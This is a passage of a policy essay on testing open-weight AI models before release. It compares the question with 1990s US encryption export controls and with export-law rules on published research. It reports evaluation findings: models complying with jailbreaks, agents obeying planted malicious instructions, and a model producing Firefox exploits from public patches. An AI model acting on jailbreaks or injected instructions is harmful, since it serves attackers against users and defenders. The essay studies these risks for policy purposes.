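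Open models lag behind closed ones partly because the laboratories with the best models choose to sell access to them and keep the weights private. If one of these laboratories released the weights of its best model, there would be no lag, and no test of an earlier closed model would have given any warning. An outright exemption would cover that release too.

### Tests by outsiders after release

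Even a reliable forecast that some open model will soon be dangerous does not identify which one, so someone still has to test the models. Governments and independent researchers already do this. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on servers it controlled for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Model | Release | Results published | Delay | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
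| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 (CAISI) | 4 months | Complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 (CAISI) | 36 days | Modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 (CAISI) | A month at most | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 (CAISI) | 22 days | Hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6 |
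| Kimi K3 | Service 16 July 2026, weights due by 27 July | 23 July 2026 (UK AISI and CAISI) | 4 days before the deadline for the weights | One complete network attack in ten attempts |
| GLM-5.3 | Weights in late August 2026 | 29 October 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 2 months | Working attacks on Firefox at about $1,000 each |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. The American models that CAISI compared with R1-0528 complied with 8% of the same requests. NIST also reported that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.

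These tests have revealed information that developers had not published. Z.AI published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, and CAISI measured all three. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but when CAISI asked it to build working attacks on software without mentioning a bad purpose, it never refused.

Repairs to Firefox's code become public before users receive the update, as is routine in software. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from these repairs to produce attacks on six Firefox releases, each needing one click from the victim. The result helps defenders, who can try to shorten the interval between publishing a repair and shipping it. But GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for about two months by the time of this finding.

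The delay is the main objection to relying on outsiders. CAISI cut its own from four months to about three weeks, but many people can download a model in three weeks. At the rate at which users were downloading gpt-oss-120b, 22 days would mean about 2.2 million downloads. (Not every model is so popular: in its first month, CAISI found, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% of the downloads of gpt-oss.)

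Kimi K3 was an exception because Moonshot offered it as a service first. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) while the weights were still private. If they had found something alarming, they could have asked Moonshot to delay releasing the weights, but no testing law required it to agree. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could also run only some of their tests.

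Outsiders' tests also often push a model less hard than real misusers would. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, although it noted that users can remove them. For biology, it checked how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct. On its main hacking test, CAISI gave V4 Pro a budget of one million tokens, counted by a weighted method, though AISI has found that recent models can make good use of far more.

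Supporters of exemption can answer that late discovery is still useful, because businesses can avoid a weak model and researchers can study the danger. The letter's signatories add that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models. The July breach of Hugging Face gives them some support. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), Hugging Face's defenders were using commercial models that restricted the very capabilities they needed, while OpenAI had reduced refusals in the models attacking them.

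This is a reason to allow capable open models, but it does little to justify exempting them from tests, since a developer can test a model before publishing it.

### What testing can achieve before release

Oktenli's main argument is that open models change after release. A closed model stays in the form its developer gave it, so a review examines what customers will use. But people fine-tune open models, compress them and connect them to tools, producing thousands of variants. He argues that a federal test of the original could be out of date within days, while users go on trusting the model because the government seemed to approve it.

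He is right that the developer loses control, and the letter's signatories concede it. But a testing duty applies before publication, when the developer can still delay the model, change it or keep it closed.

GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can fit such a test into an open release. On 14 August Z.AI announced a two-week delay for safety work, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.AI acknowledges in its model description, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability grew faster than it expected. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of turning flaws into working attacks. Z.AI then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

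The same case also partly supports Oktenli. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another company with enough chips and skill could have attempted something similar. A test of GLM-5.2 exactly as Z.AI released it would have missed that possibility. A worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss would only partly solve this problem.

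Testing also doesn't stop a release unless someone has decided what result is unacceptable. Z.AI evaluated GLM-5.3, and the published model could still build the Firefox attacks. The benefits to defenders may have justified the release, but Z.AI made that judgement alone, and a law that required only testing would still have left the decision to Z.AI.

Oktenli would move government testing to the systems people run, including their tools, permissions and network access. That makes sense for a bank or a power company that wants to know whether its own agent is safe. But a criminal group will not submit its agent for inspection, so the test would miss the users who worry governments most. Oktenli would also encourage open-weight developers to publish evaluations that others can repeat, which suggests that he, too, thinks a test of the original model is informative. His article ends with the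 principle that "Capability should trigger scrutiny". Amodei could agree with that principle, and it is hard to reconcile with an exemption that ignores capability.

### Kimi K3 and the limits of national law

An American testing duty would not bind Moonshot, which is based in Beijing. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and improperly distilling American models. If he is right, Moonshot has already evaded rules stricter than a testing duty. Oktenli concludes that any policy making American open models slower or more expensive to release would benefit China.

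The premise is strongest when a foreign open model already offers the capability in question, because stopping an American developer from publishing the same thing then adds little safety. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, does not offer the hacking capability of the leading American models. On average it reached step 17 of the 32 in "The Last Ones", while they reached step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average.

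An American laboratory that published a model of that strength would therefore give attackers capabilities they cannot get from K3. K3's existence is a reason to exempt American open models that are no more capable than K3, which a test would be least likely to block anyway.

Foreign closed models are also beyond the reach of testing duties, yet few people conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic should be exempt. Supporters of exemption could answer that open models compete differently, because developers around the world choose one as a foundation and build on it for years. A month's delay may therefore lead some developers to choose a Chinese rival. That loss would matter, but a delay of two weeks, the time Z.AI took, would drive away fewer developers.

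Governments also have some influence where they have no jurisdiction. Z.AI tested GLM-5.3 with outside partners although no American law required it, and the British and American institutes tested K3 even though Moonshot had no duty to have it tested. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* points out that the United States has no detailed safety standards for its own models yet, so it is unclear what Chinese developers would have to meet.

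American law applies to American companies that host or use Chinese models, but Amodei explains that this does little to prevent misuse because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He accepts that testing must be global to be effective and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because it has its own interest in preventing them.

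That is a hope, and the premise still has considerable force because a national duty cannot stop a determined foreign developer from releasing untested models. But exempting domestic developers would not stop this either, and it would add untested American models to the foreign ones.

### What testing costs

Oktenli argues that large companies can absorb "months of legal and compliance costs" while small developers and research groups cannot. Mishcon de Reya agrees that a wealthy laboratory can bear mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team, but neither gives a figure.

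The computing for these tests is cheap. At AISI's estimated price per run for GLM-5.2, all 350 attempts in the main hacking test would cost about $400 at most, and ten full runs of a simulated network attack would add $460.

Most of the expense comes from building the simulated networks, writing and grading the biology questions, recruiting people for uplift studies and paying the lawyers. Suppose all this costs $2 million. Developer B, the invented firm from earlier, might be able to absorb that, since it is nearly 7% of B's $30 million annual revenue but less than 2% of the $110 million B spent on training. For a university group that trained a model for $500,000, it would be four times the cost of the model and could end the project.

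Whether small developers would have to pay for testing depends on where the threshold lies. Under Amodei's proposal, the university's model would be too weak to need testing. Mishcon de Reya calls this "the right structure". The developers whose open models come closest to the frontier are also not small by every measure. Z.AI had only $105 million of revenue in 2025, which would put it well below California's $500 million threshold, but by July 2026 its market value was about $65 billion, so it can afford testers.

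Delay may be a bigger burden than money. If open models trail closed ones by four months, a 30-day review takes up a quarter of that time, and a rival may release something better before the review ends. A start-up with one model has nothing else to sell while it waits, unlike a company with ten products. But this is a stronger argument for fast reviews than for no reviews.

### The charge of regulatory capture

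Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape rules to benefit themselves at the public's expense. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. He and other critics argue that AI safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

Anthropic does have something to gain. It sells access to closed models and loses customers to free models that are nearly as good. Its other proposals, tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, would also slow its Chinese competitors. But the tests it wants would apply to its own models, and it opposes the ban on Chinese models that would protect it most directly. It also endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and allowed the state's attorney general to sue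 companies that did not comply. These positions don't fully refute the charge of self-interest, since Anthropic can pay for such tests more easily than its smaller rivals can.

OpenAI's position is less clear. It sells closed models, but it has also published gpt-oss and signed the letter. According to Axios, it has joined Anthropic in warning Washington about powerful open-weight models, and its president, Greg Brockman, repeated the warning after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. A spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI has not explained how that framework would treat open weights. In Massachusetts, it endorsed a version of the bill that omitted the independent tests and the power to sue.

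The companies that defend open models have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run them, so a free model can increase its sales no matter who made it. It offers Kimi K3 to its customers and lists the supported hardware as Blackwell, the type of chip that Kratsios accuses Moonshot of acquiring illegally. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computing power that customers can use to run open models. Meta has published models of its own, and many of the smaller signatories build products on models that they could not afford to train.

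Both sides have money at stake, so their motives cancel out to some extent, and their claims have to be judged on the evidence. The charge of capture is most useful as a warning about who sets the threshold. Mishcon de Reya thinks AI laboratories should not set it alone, and the measured lags between open and closed models show why the choice matters. If a law required tests of any model as capable as today's best closed models, the leading open-weight developers would probably reach that threshold within a year. They would then lose their exemption unless somebody raised the threshold, so whoever had the power to raise it would decide how long the exemption lasted.

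## Cryptography controls and the release of source code

For decades the United States restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Anyone with a copy of encryption software could pass it on, and foreign programmers could write their own. In January 2000 the government stopped requiring licences for most public encryption source code, the text in which programmers write software, and asked publishers only to notify it. Supporters of open-weight models often cite this decision as a precedent. Its relevance depends on why the government relaxed the controls and how closely model weights resemble encryption code.

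### A munition until 1996

Until the end of 1996, most encryption products were on the United States Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, and a company needed a State Department licence to export them. American intelligence agencies read foreign communications, and good encryption makes that slow or impossible. The controls did not cover domestic sales. From 1992 the department gave quick approval to mass-market software with keys of 40 bits or fewer, so some companies sold a weak version abroad and a stronger one to Americans.

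President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department on 15 November 1996. In the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), he cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the encryption market's importance to the American economy. Products designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List.

An executive order issued the same day, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), attached conditions. It determined that exports could harm national security even where foreign companies sold comparable products, and that the facts about those products were too sensitive for courts or the public to examine. An exporter could not insist on a licence by showing that a foreign rival sold the same product, although the Secretary of Commerce could consider such evidence. The order also required the Commerce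 Department to control encryption software because of its "functional capacity", regardless of any information the software might convey.

American export law generally does not control published information. But *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a 30 December rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, kept encryption software under control even after publication. Anyone could export a printed book of source code, but the same code on a diskette or CD remained controlled, and the bureau reserved the option of controlling print that a scanner could read. Posting code on the internet counted as an export unless the person who posted it took precautions against downloads from abroad.

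The rule sorted products largely by key length. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for release after a single review, which might take seven days. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys during a two-year transition, but only if they committed to key recovery, a design that lets officials with legal authority read messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge. They had to submit a business plan and keep to it to renew their eligibility every six months. The bureau decided case by case on most stronger products without key recovery.

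### Key length as a tier

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 × 10¹², and each further bit doubles the number. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try the keys one after another. For a key of n bits, trying all of them takes:

full search time = 2ⁿ ÷ keys tested per second

On average, the attacker finds the right key halfway through.

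The Commerce Department's rule, with its 40-bit tier, was four weeks old when RSA Data Security, an American encryption company, offered prizes in January 1997 for breaking messages encrypted with keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke the 40-bit message the same day. Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, reported that about 250 idle university computers, testing 100 billion keys an hour, found the key in just under 3.5 hours and would have needed 11 hours to try every key.

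A 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values, 65,536 times as many as a 40-bit key, and Goldberg's computers would have needed 82 years to try them all. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took less than a year and spent under $250,000 to build a machine for this kind of search. In July 1998 the machine found a 56-bit key for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's standard cipher, in 56 hours, testing more than 88 billion keys a second. According to Rambus' *des key search*, most of the money went on research and design, so a second machine would have cost much less.

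*Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, Clayton's survey from the University of Cambridge, lists the average speeds of these and other attacks. The last column below gives the formula's result for each speed.

| Key length | Attack | Keys per second | Key found after | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 200 volunteers, August 1995 | 4.5 million | 32 hours | 68 hours |
| 40 bits | Goldberg, January 1997 | 28 million | 3.5 hours | 11 hours |
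| 48 bits | Swiss-led group, February 1997 | 144 million | 13 days | 23 days |
| 56 bits (DES) | Volunteers, 1997 | 4.8 billion | About 90 days | 174 days |
| 56 bits (DES) | EFF's machine, July 1998 | 89 billion | 56 hours | 9.4 days |
| 56 bits (DES) | EFF's machine and volunteers, January 1999 | 199 billion | 22 hours | 4.2 days |
| 64 bits | Volunteers, as of October 2001 | 157 billion (current speed) | Not yet found after 1,470 days | 3.7 years |

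Most of these attackers had no special hardware. The 48-bit search used 3,500 computers and reached 1.5 trillion keys an hour, according to the press release in Farber (1997), *Swiss-based Ph.D. Student Solves 48-bit Key in RSA Data*. For the January 1999 record, nearly 100,000 ordinary PCs worked alongside the machine, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

The government raised its limits after these demonstrations. In September 1998, two months after EFF's machine found its key, the administration said it would drop the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. The January 2000 rule freed mass-market products up to 64 bits and let companies sell products of any key length to private customers abroad, usually after a technical review. In June 2002 the export office, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), let companies export mass-market products above 64 bits to most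 countries without a licence after a 30-day review. Hardware alone does not explain these last steps, because the volunteers had still not found a 64-bit key in 2001.

Training-compute thresholds also become outdated, because better methods make the models below them more capable. In cryptography, faster computers instead made the products that companies could freely sell abroad less safe for their users. Cryptographers could also respond by lengthening keys, and AI regulators have no equivalent remedy. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user, so a full search of 128-bit keys would take about 10²⁰ years at the speed of EFF's machine.

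### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

While advances in hardware were undermining the tiers, three Americans challenged the controls in court. All three argued that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a book that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a diskette with the same code, and the department classified it as a munition. It pointed out that the diskette held each program in its own file, which a user could easily turn into working software, while a reader of the book would first have to type or scan the code.

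Karn sued, and in March 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against him. The judge held that the law barred courts from reviewing the department's classification. He assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech, but found that the government was regulating what the diskette could do rather than the ideas on it. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule survives if it serves an important public interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. In January 1997 the appeals court sent the case back because control of encryption exports had passed to the Commerce Department, and the lower court had not ruled again when the 2000 rule ended the dispute.

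Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, invented a cipher called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it with the source code. The State Department told him, in effect, that he needed an arms exporter's licence. In April 1996 a federal judge in California held that source code is speech. She later struck down the State and Commerce Departments' licensing rules as they applied to him.

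In May 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It found that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. Officials could refuse a licence on broad national-security grounds, there was no firm deadline for deciding an application once it reached the President, and the applicant could not appeal to a court. The dissenting judge thought that people use source code mainly to make computers do things and only occasionally to communicate.

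The majority did not say that all software is expressive, and it left open whether object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, would get the same protection. In September 1999 the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case before a larger panel, but after the 2000 rule it returned the case to the trial judge instead. She dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

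Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a chapter of his textbook in print but would need a licence to export it electronically. The trial judge sided with the government in 1998 because he considered source code a functional device. The appeals court reversed him in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about programming, but that a court must also weigh the code's function. It sent the case back for the judge to consider the new export regulations, and did not decide whether the old ones had been constitutional.

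Junger's case therefore left a standing appeals-court ruling that source code is speech, but none of the three cases produced a final ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish it, and the Supreme Court did not take up the question. In 2001, an appeals court in New York held that even object code counts as speech, but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs because the order targeted what the program did.

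### Notification in place of a licence

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, let anyone export publicly available encryption source code without review if, by the time of export, they had told the bureau where the code was on the internet or sent it a copy. An email was enough, and the bureau estimated that a notification would take five minutes. People who later used the code did not have to report anything.

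Under the rule, sending encryption to Iran or North Korea remained illegal, but posting code where anybody could download it no longer counted as knowingly exporting it there. The publisher did not have to screen downloads or investigate who was making them. Foreign companies could build products on the code without an American review.

Later rules narrowed what remained:

- In 2002 the bureau gave the same terms to public source code whose owner charged royalties on commercial products made from it. The 2000 rule had treated such code separately.
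- In January 2011 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) took most public object code out of the export regulations altogether. The official summary, which Visual Compliance's *publicly available mass market encryption software* reproduces, reasons that nothing restricted people from making such software public and that afterwards any user could download it.
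- In 2016 the bureau removed public source code from the regulations as well, once its publisher had given notice.
- In March 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) ended the notice requirement except for "non-standard cryptography", meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and that nobody has otherwise published. The bureau expected 80% fewer notifications about public encryption software.

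The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* contains the present rule. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains it to programmers as a two-part test. Encryption source code is outside the regulations if it is public and either uses standard cryptography or comes with the required email.

A programmer who posts her own version of a standard cipher does not have to notify the government. If she posts a program built on a method that counts as non-standard, she must email its web address, or a copy, to the Commerce Department and to a coordinator at the National Security Agency (NSA). She must notify them again if the address changes, but not each time she posts a new version at the same address.

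If a developer keeps her encryption source code private and sells it, the controls apply again. Under the standard exception to licensing, she may supply it to any buyer in a list of favoured countries, and to non-government buyers elsewhere outside the embargoed states, according to a table from the Bureau of Industry and Security. A government ministry in a country not on the list could download her published code freely, but she would need a licence to sell it the private version. Since publication does not make a cipher weaker, this difference makes sense only because the government has accepted that it cannot choose who receives published code.

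Notification gives the NSA an early look at an unfamiliar method and requires almost no effort from the publisher. It does not let anyone stop the release, and because notice is due only when the code is published, the government may learn of it when everyone else does. A similar rule for AI would have to specify how long before release the developer must give notice and what must come with it.

### Why the government gave way

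The government had several reasons to retreat by 1999, and its published rules do not rank them.

Strong foreign encryption products were easy to find. In June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Controls on American exports do little to stop a buyer who can get equivalent protection elsewhere. But foreign availability alone cannot have been decisive, since Clinton had acknowledged it in 1996 and ruled that exporters could not rely on it.

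It mattered more through its effect on trade. American companies were losing sales to those foreign products, and online shopping could not grow without encryption that customers trusted. More than half the members of the House had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The 2000 rule records that companies feared a European plan to let encryption move freely among member states and other chosen countries, and the bureau promised to prevent any disadvantage to American exporters. Commerce best explains why the government relaxed the controls so broadly, including on products of every key length that no court had told it to release.

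The lawsuits explain less of that breadth, because the plaintiffs wanted to publish source code, not sell finished products. Their timing fits the source-code part of the rule well, since the administration announced its new policy on 16 September 1999, four months after Bernstein won on appeal. By freeing public source code, the administration gave the three plaintiffs most of what they wanted and avoided a ruling that might have limited its power over other software.

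Open-source distribution probably shaped the form of the rule more than the decision to relax it. The bureau wrote that it acted partly to take account of the "open source" approach to software development. Volunteers in many countries were writing programs together and posting changes every day, and requiring a licence for each change would have been unworkable. An email with the project's address suited this way of working. AI developers face less of this pressure because they publish a few large models a year and can plan for a test before each one.

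### What the controls achieved and what they cost

In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the controls had helped delay the spread of strong encryption abroad. Most people use whatever encryption their software provides, so a 40-bit limit on American browsers and office programs left a great deal of foreign traffic easy to read. How much the intelligence agencies gained is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the controls' drawbacks.

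The controls did much less to stop people who went looking for strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. In 1997 PGP's publisher used the exception for print to get around the distinction that Karn had challenged. It exported the source code of a new version in books totaling more than 6,000 pages, and volunteers in Europe spent about a thousand hours scanning the pages and rebuilding the program.

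The export limits harmed ordinary users. A foreign customer with a 40-bit browser had encryption that a student could break in an afternoon. Goldberg complained that the limits also weakened security inside the United States, and the National Research Council's committee agreed that they had made strong products harder to get there. A company that did not want to maintain two versions had a reason to sell the weak one everywhere.

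Some of the damage appeared only in 2015. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s, websites had to support "export-grade" methods for foreign browsers, with public keys limited to 512 bits. (Public keys need more bits than the keys in the table because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number, which is much quicker than trying every value.) Many servers still accepted these methods fifteen years after the limits ended.

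In March 2015 researchers from Microsoft, the French institute Inria and elsewhere published an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public wireless connection, could alter the browser's opening message so that it asked for an export-grade key. The server supplied one, and several major browsers accepted it because of a bug. The attacker could then factor the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and read or change the traffic. More than a third of the websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable when the researchers scanned them.

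A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It exploited another method of agreeing on keys, which export rules had limited to 512 bits. About 8% of the million most popular secure websites still supported the 512-bit version. Because many servers used the same large number in the calculation, the researchers could do most of the computation once, in about a week, and then break individual connections in a minute or two. Most victims of either attack would have been using browsers and websites that export rules had not restricted for years.

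### How far the comparison with model weights holds

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Criminals and foreign armies also benefit because it hides their messages, but the same ciphers protect bank customers. A capable AI model has defensive uses too, but it may also help its user attack someone else. The benefits of spreading strong encryption may therefore have been larger, relative to its dangers, than those of spreading a model that can help make a weapon.

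The lesson of FREAK and Logjam applies only to some rules for AI. Those attacks worked because the government had in effect required companies to ship a defective product. A duty to test a model does not make the model worse. A rule that let developers publish only models with weakened defensive skills would be much closer to the 1990s mistake, because security staff would have worse tools than attackers who ignored the law.

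The two technologies also differ in who can make them. Bernstein wrote Snuffle as a student, and a competent programmer can turn a published description of a cipher into working code in days. Controlling the code achieved little when the ideas were already in libraries. A published description of a model's design does not give the reader its weights, and producing them can cost over $100 million, as in Developer B's case. A government can identify the few organisations able to spend that much and impose a duty on each of them before publication, but it could never have done so for everyone able to write a cipher.

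This advantage disappears once a developer publishes the weights. The comparison with encryption is therefore a strong argument against controls that try to recall or contain published weights, but a weak one against duties that apply while the developer still has the only copy. Foreign developers also limit the advantage, as the 805 foreign encryption products did for encryption controls, though far fewer organisations can train a model near the frontier.

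Printing would no longer offer a way around the rules. The trillion-parameter model described earlier occupies 1.05 terabytes. At two printed characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page, the book would run to 700 million pages, more than 100,000 times the length of the PGP set. Readers would also learn little from it. Although a trained person can follow the instructions in source code, a list of weights reveals very little about what information the model contains until someone runs the model or analyses it with special tools.

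Lawyers disagree about whether this matters for free speech. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in the journal Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. In his view, Bernstein and Junger won protection for code that people write and read, and nobody reads weights to learn what their author thinks. Opponents can reply that researchers exchange weights to study them, that the New York ruling treated object code as speech although hardly anyone reads it, and that a developer makes many choices in training about what a model will say. Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for a bare file of numbers, but the old cases settle too little to predict how a court would rule.

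Whether weights are speech would matter less for a testing duty than for a licence. A developer who must test a model and may then publish it whatever the result loses some time and money, but does not have to ask permission to speak. If weights are speech, a rule that lets officials block publication would face the objections the judges raised in Bernstein: broad discretion, no firm deadline and no appeal. Anthropic's draft bill avoids the worst of these by making the government go to court first. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an order at once, and an open-weight developer with a model ready to publish would be well placed to challenge it.

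## What export law counts as published, and its exceptions

Most dual-use information, meaning information with both civilian and military uses, falls outside export control once it is public, though the encryption rules of the 1990s were an exception. Export licences let a government decide whether a particular foreign buyer should have certain information, but refusing one achieves little if the buyer can read the same information in a library. If controls still applied after publication, they would also cover every teacher, librarian and translator who passed the information on. In the United States, freedom of speech is a further reason not to control published information.

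### The American definition

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover American exports of dual-use goods, software and "technology", which here means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software from the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include public libraries, open conferences, and websites that anyone can visit. Material that is sold still counts as published if anyone willing to pay can buy a copy. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a model can lose its open-source exemption if its developer charges for access.

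If model weights count as technology or software, weights on a public website under the MIT licence are clearly published. Weights behind an API are not published, because customers never receive them. Meta's first LLaMA model was not published when Meta gave it to approved researchers on condition that they did not share it. Its status after the model leaked is less clear, because the section does not specify who must have made the information available.

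Llama 4 is probably published in this sense, because Meta's licence lets users pass on copies under the same terms. The licence's restriction on very large companies disqualifies the model from the European exemption but would not bring it back under American export control.

The section has two exceptions. Paragraph (b) keeps some published encryption software under export control, and paragraph (c) does the same for certain files used to make guns. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) contained only the encryption exception. The Commerce Department added the gun-file exception in January 2020.

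### The international and European versions

Many other countries take their wording from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items. Its *Control Lists* have no legal force until a member writes them into its own law. Global Affairs Canada publishes the general note on technology, which exempts information "in the public domain", "basic scientific research" and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* contains the same exemptions.

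A separate note exempts software in the public domain. Here, the phrase means that people can get the software without restrictions on passing it on, not that its copyright has expired. Software with a copyright notice can still qualify. The GNU Project, which develops free software, once feared that a revision of the lists would restrict its work, but then found that the exemption was still in place.

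The EU's Dual-Use Regulation controls exports from the EU to the rest of the world. Unlike Wassenaar's list, its list of controlled items binds every member state directly, according to the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025), but national governments decide on individual licences. An earlier edition of the list, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2199* (2019), repeats the Wassenaar note on technology almost word for word.

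### Fundamental research

Scientists share results long before they publish them, so a rule that protected only published work would require them to get licences for drafts and conversations. President Reagan addressed this in a 1985 directive that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify the research if national security required control.

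American export rules now exclude technology and software that result from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, tells its staff that they lose this exclusion if they let a sponsor approve their publications or accept limits on the nationality of the research team. The exclusion still applies if a journal rejects the paper, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. It does not cover controlled technology supplied for the research.

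The European exemption for basic scientific research covers only work that aims mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles, and not primarily at a practical goal. Suppose a university team develops a controlled technique for making a vaccine and plans to publish everything. In America, the plan to publish would normally be enough to exempt the work, provided that no sponsor can veto publication. In Europe, the team might need a licence to send its draft to a colleague in Brazil, because a vaccine is a practical goal.

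### A licence before publication and none afterwards

An American company needs a licence to email a controlled design to one customer in a restricted country. Strangely, these exclusions mean that it normally does not need one to post the design on its public website, where that customer and everyone else can read it.

The arrangement works reasonably well because companies rarely want to give away valuable designs, so they already keep secret much of what a licence requirement would otherwise restrict. Open-weight developers, however, deliberately publish their most valuable product.

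American and European rules also differ on when the exclusion begins. Under official guidance for scientists in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), a researcher could send a paper to a foreign journal without a licence because publication would make the results public. The current section 734.7 still covers manuscripts that authors submit with the intention of publishing them. Other commitments may still bind the author. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a Department of Energy grant required clearance before publication. A researcher who ignored that condition would not break the export rules, but could face penalties under other laws.

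The European note exempts information that is already in the public domain. On a strict reading, a manuscript is not yet in the public domain when its author sends it to an editor abroad, so the author may need a licence to submit it for publication.

| What someone does with controlled, unclassified technology | American dual-use rules | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Emails it privately to a buyer in a restricted country | Licence | Licence |
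| Submits it to a foreign journal for publication | No licence | Licence, on the Dutch government's reading |
| Posts it on an open website | No licence, apart from the encryption and gun-file exceptions | Unsettled |
| Passes it on after lawful publication | No licence, with the same exceptions | No licence |

### The bird flu manuscript

The Dutch government applied the strict reading in 2012. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Fouchier's team wanted to publish its method in the American journal *Science*.

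In December 2011 an American biosecurity board recommended leaving some details out of a manuscript. It accepted a revised version the following March, although a third of its members still objected. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board had no legal authority to control publication.

On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that anyone sending the detailed findings of Fouchier's H5N1 study outside the EU needed an export permit (CIDRAP News, *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, 2012). The virus was on the EU's control list, which also covered technology for producing it. According to Enemark's *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations* (2017), this was the first time a European government had required a scientist to get a permit before submitting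 a manuscript to an international journal.

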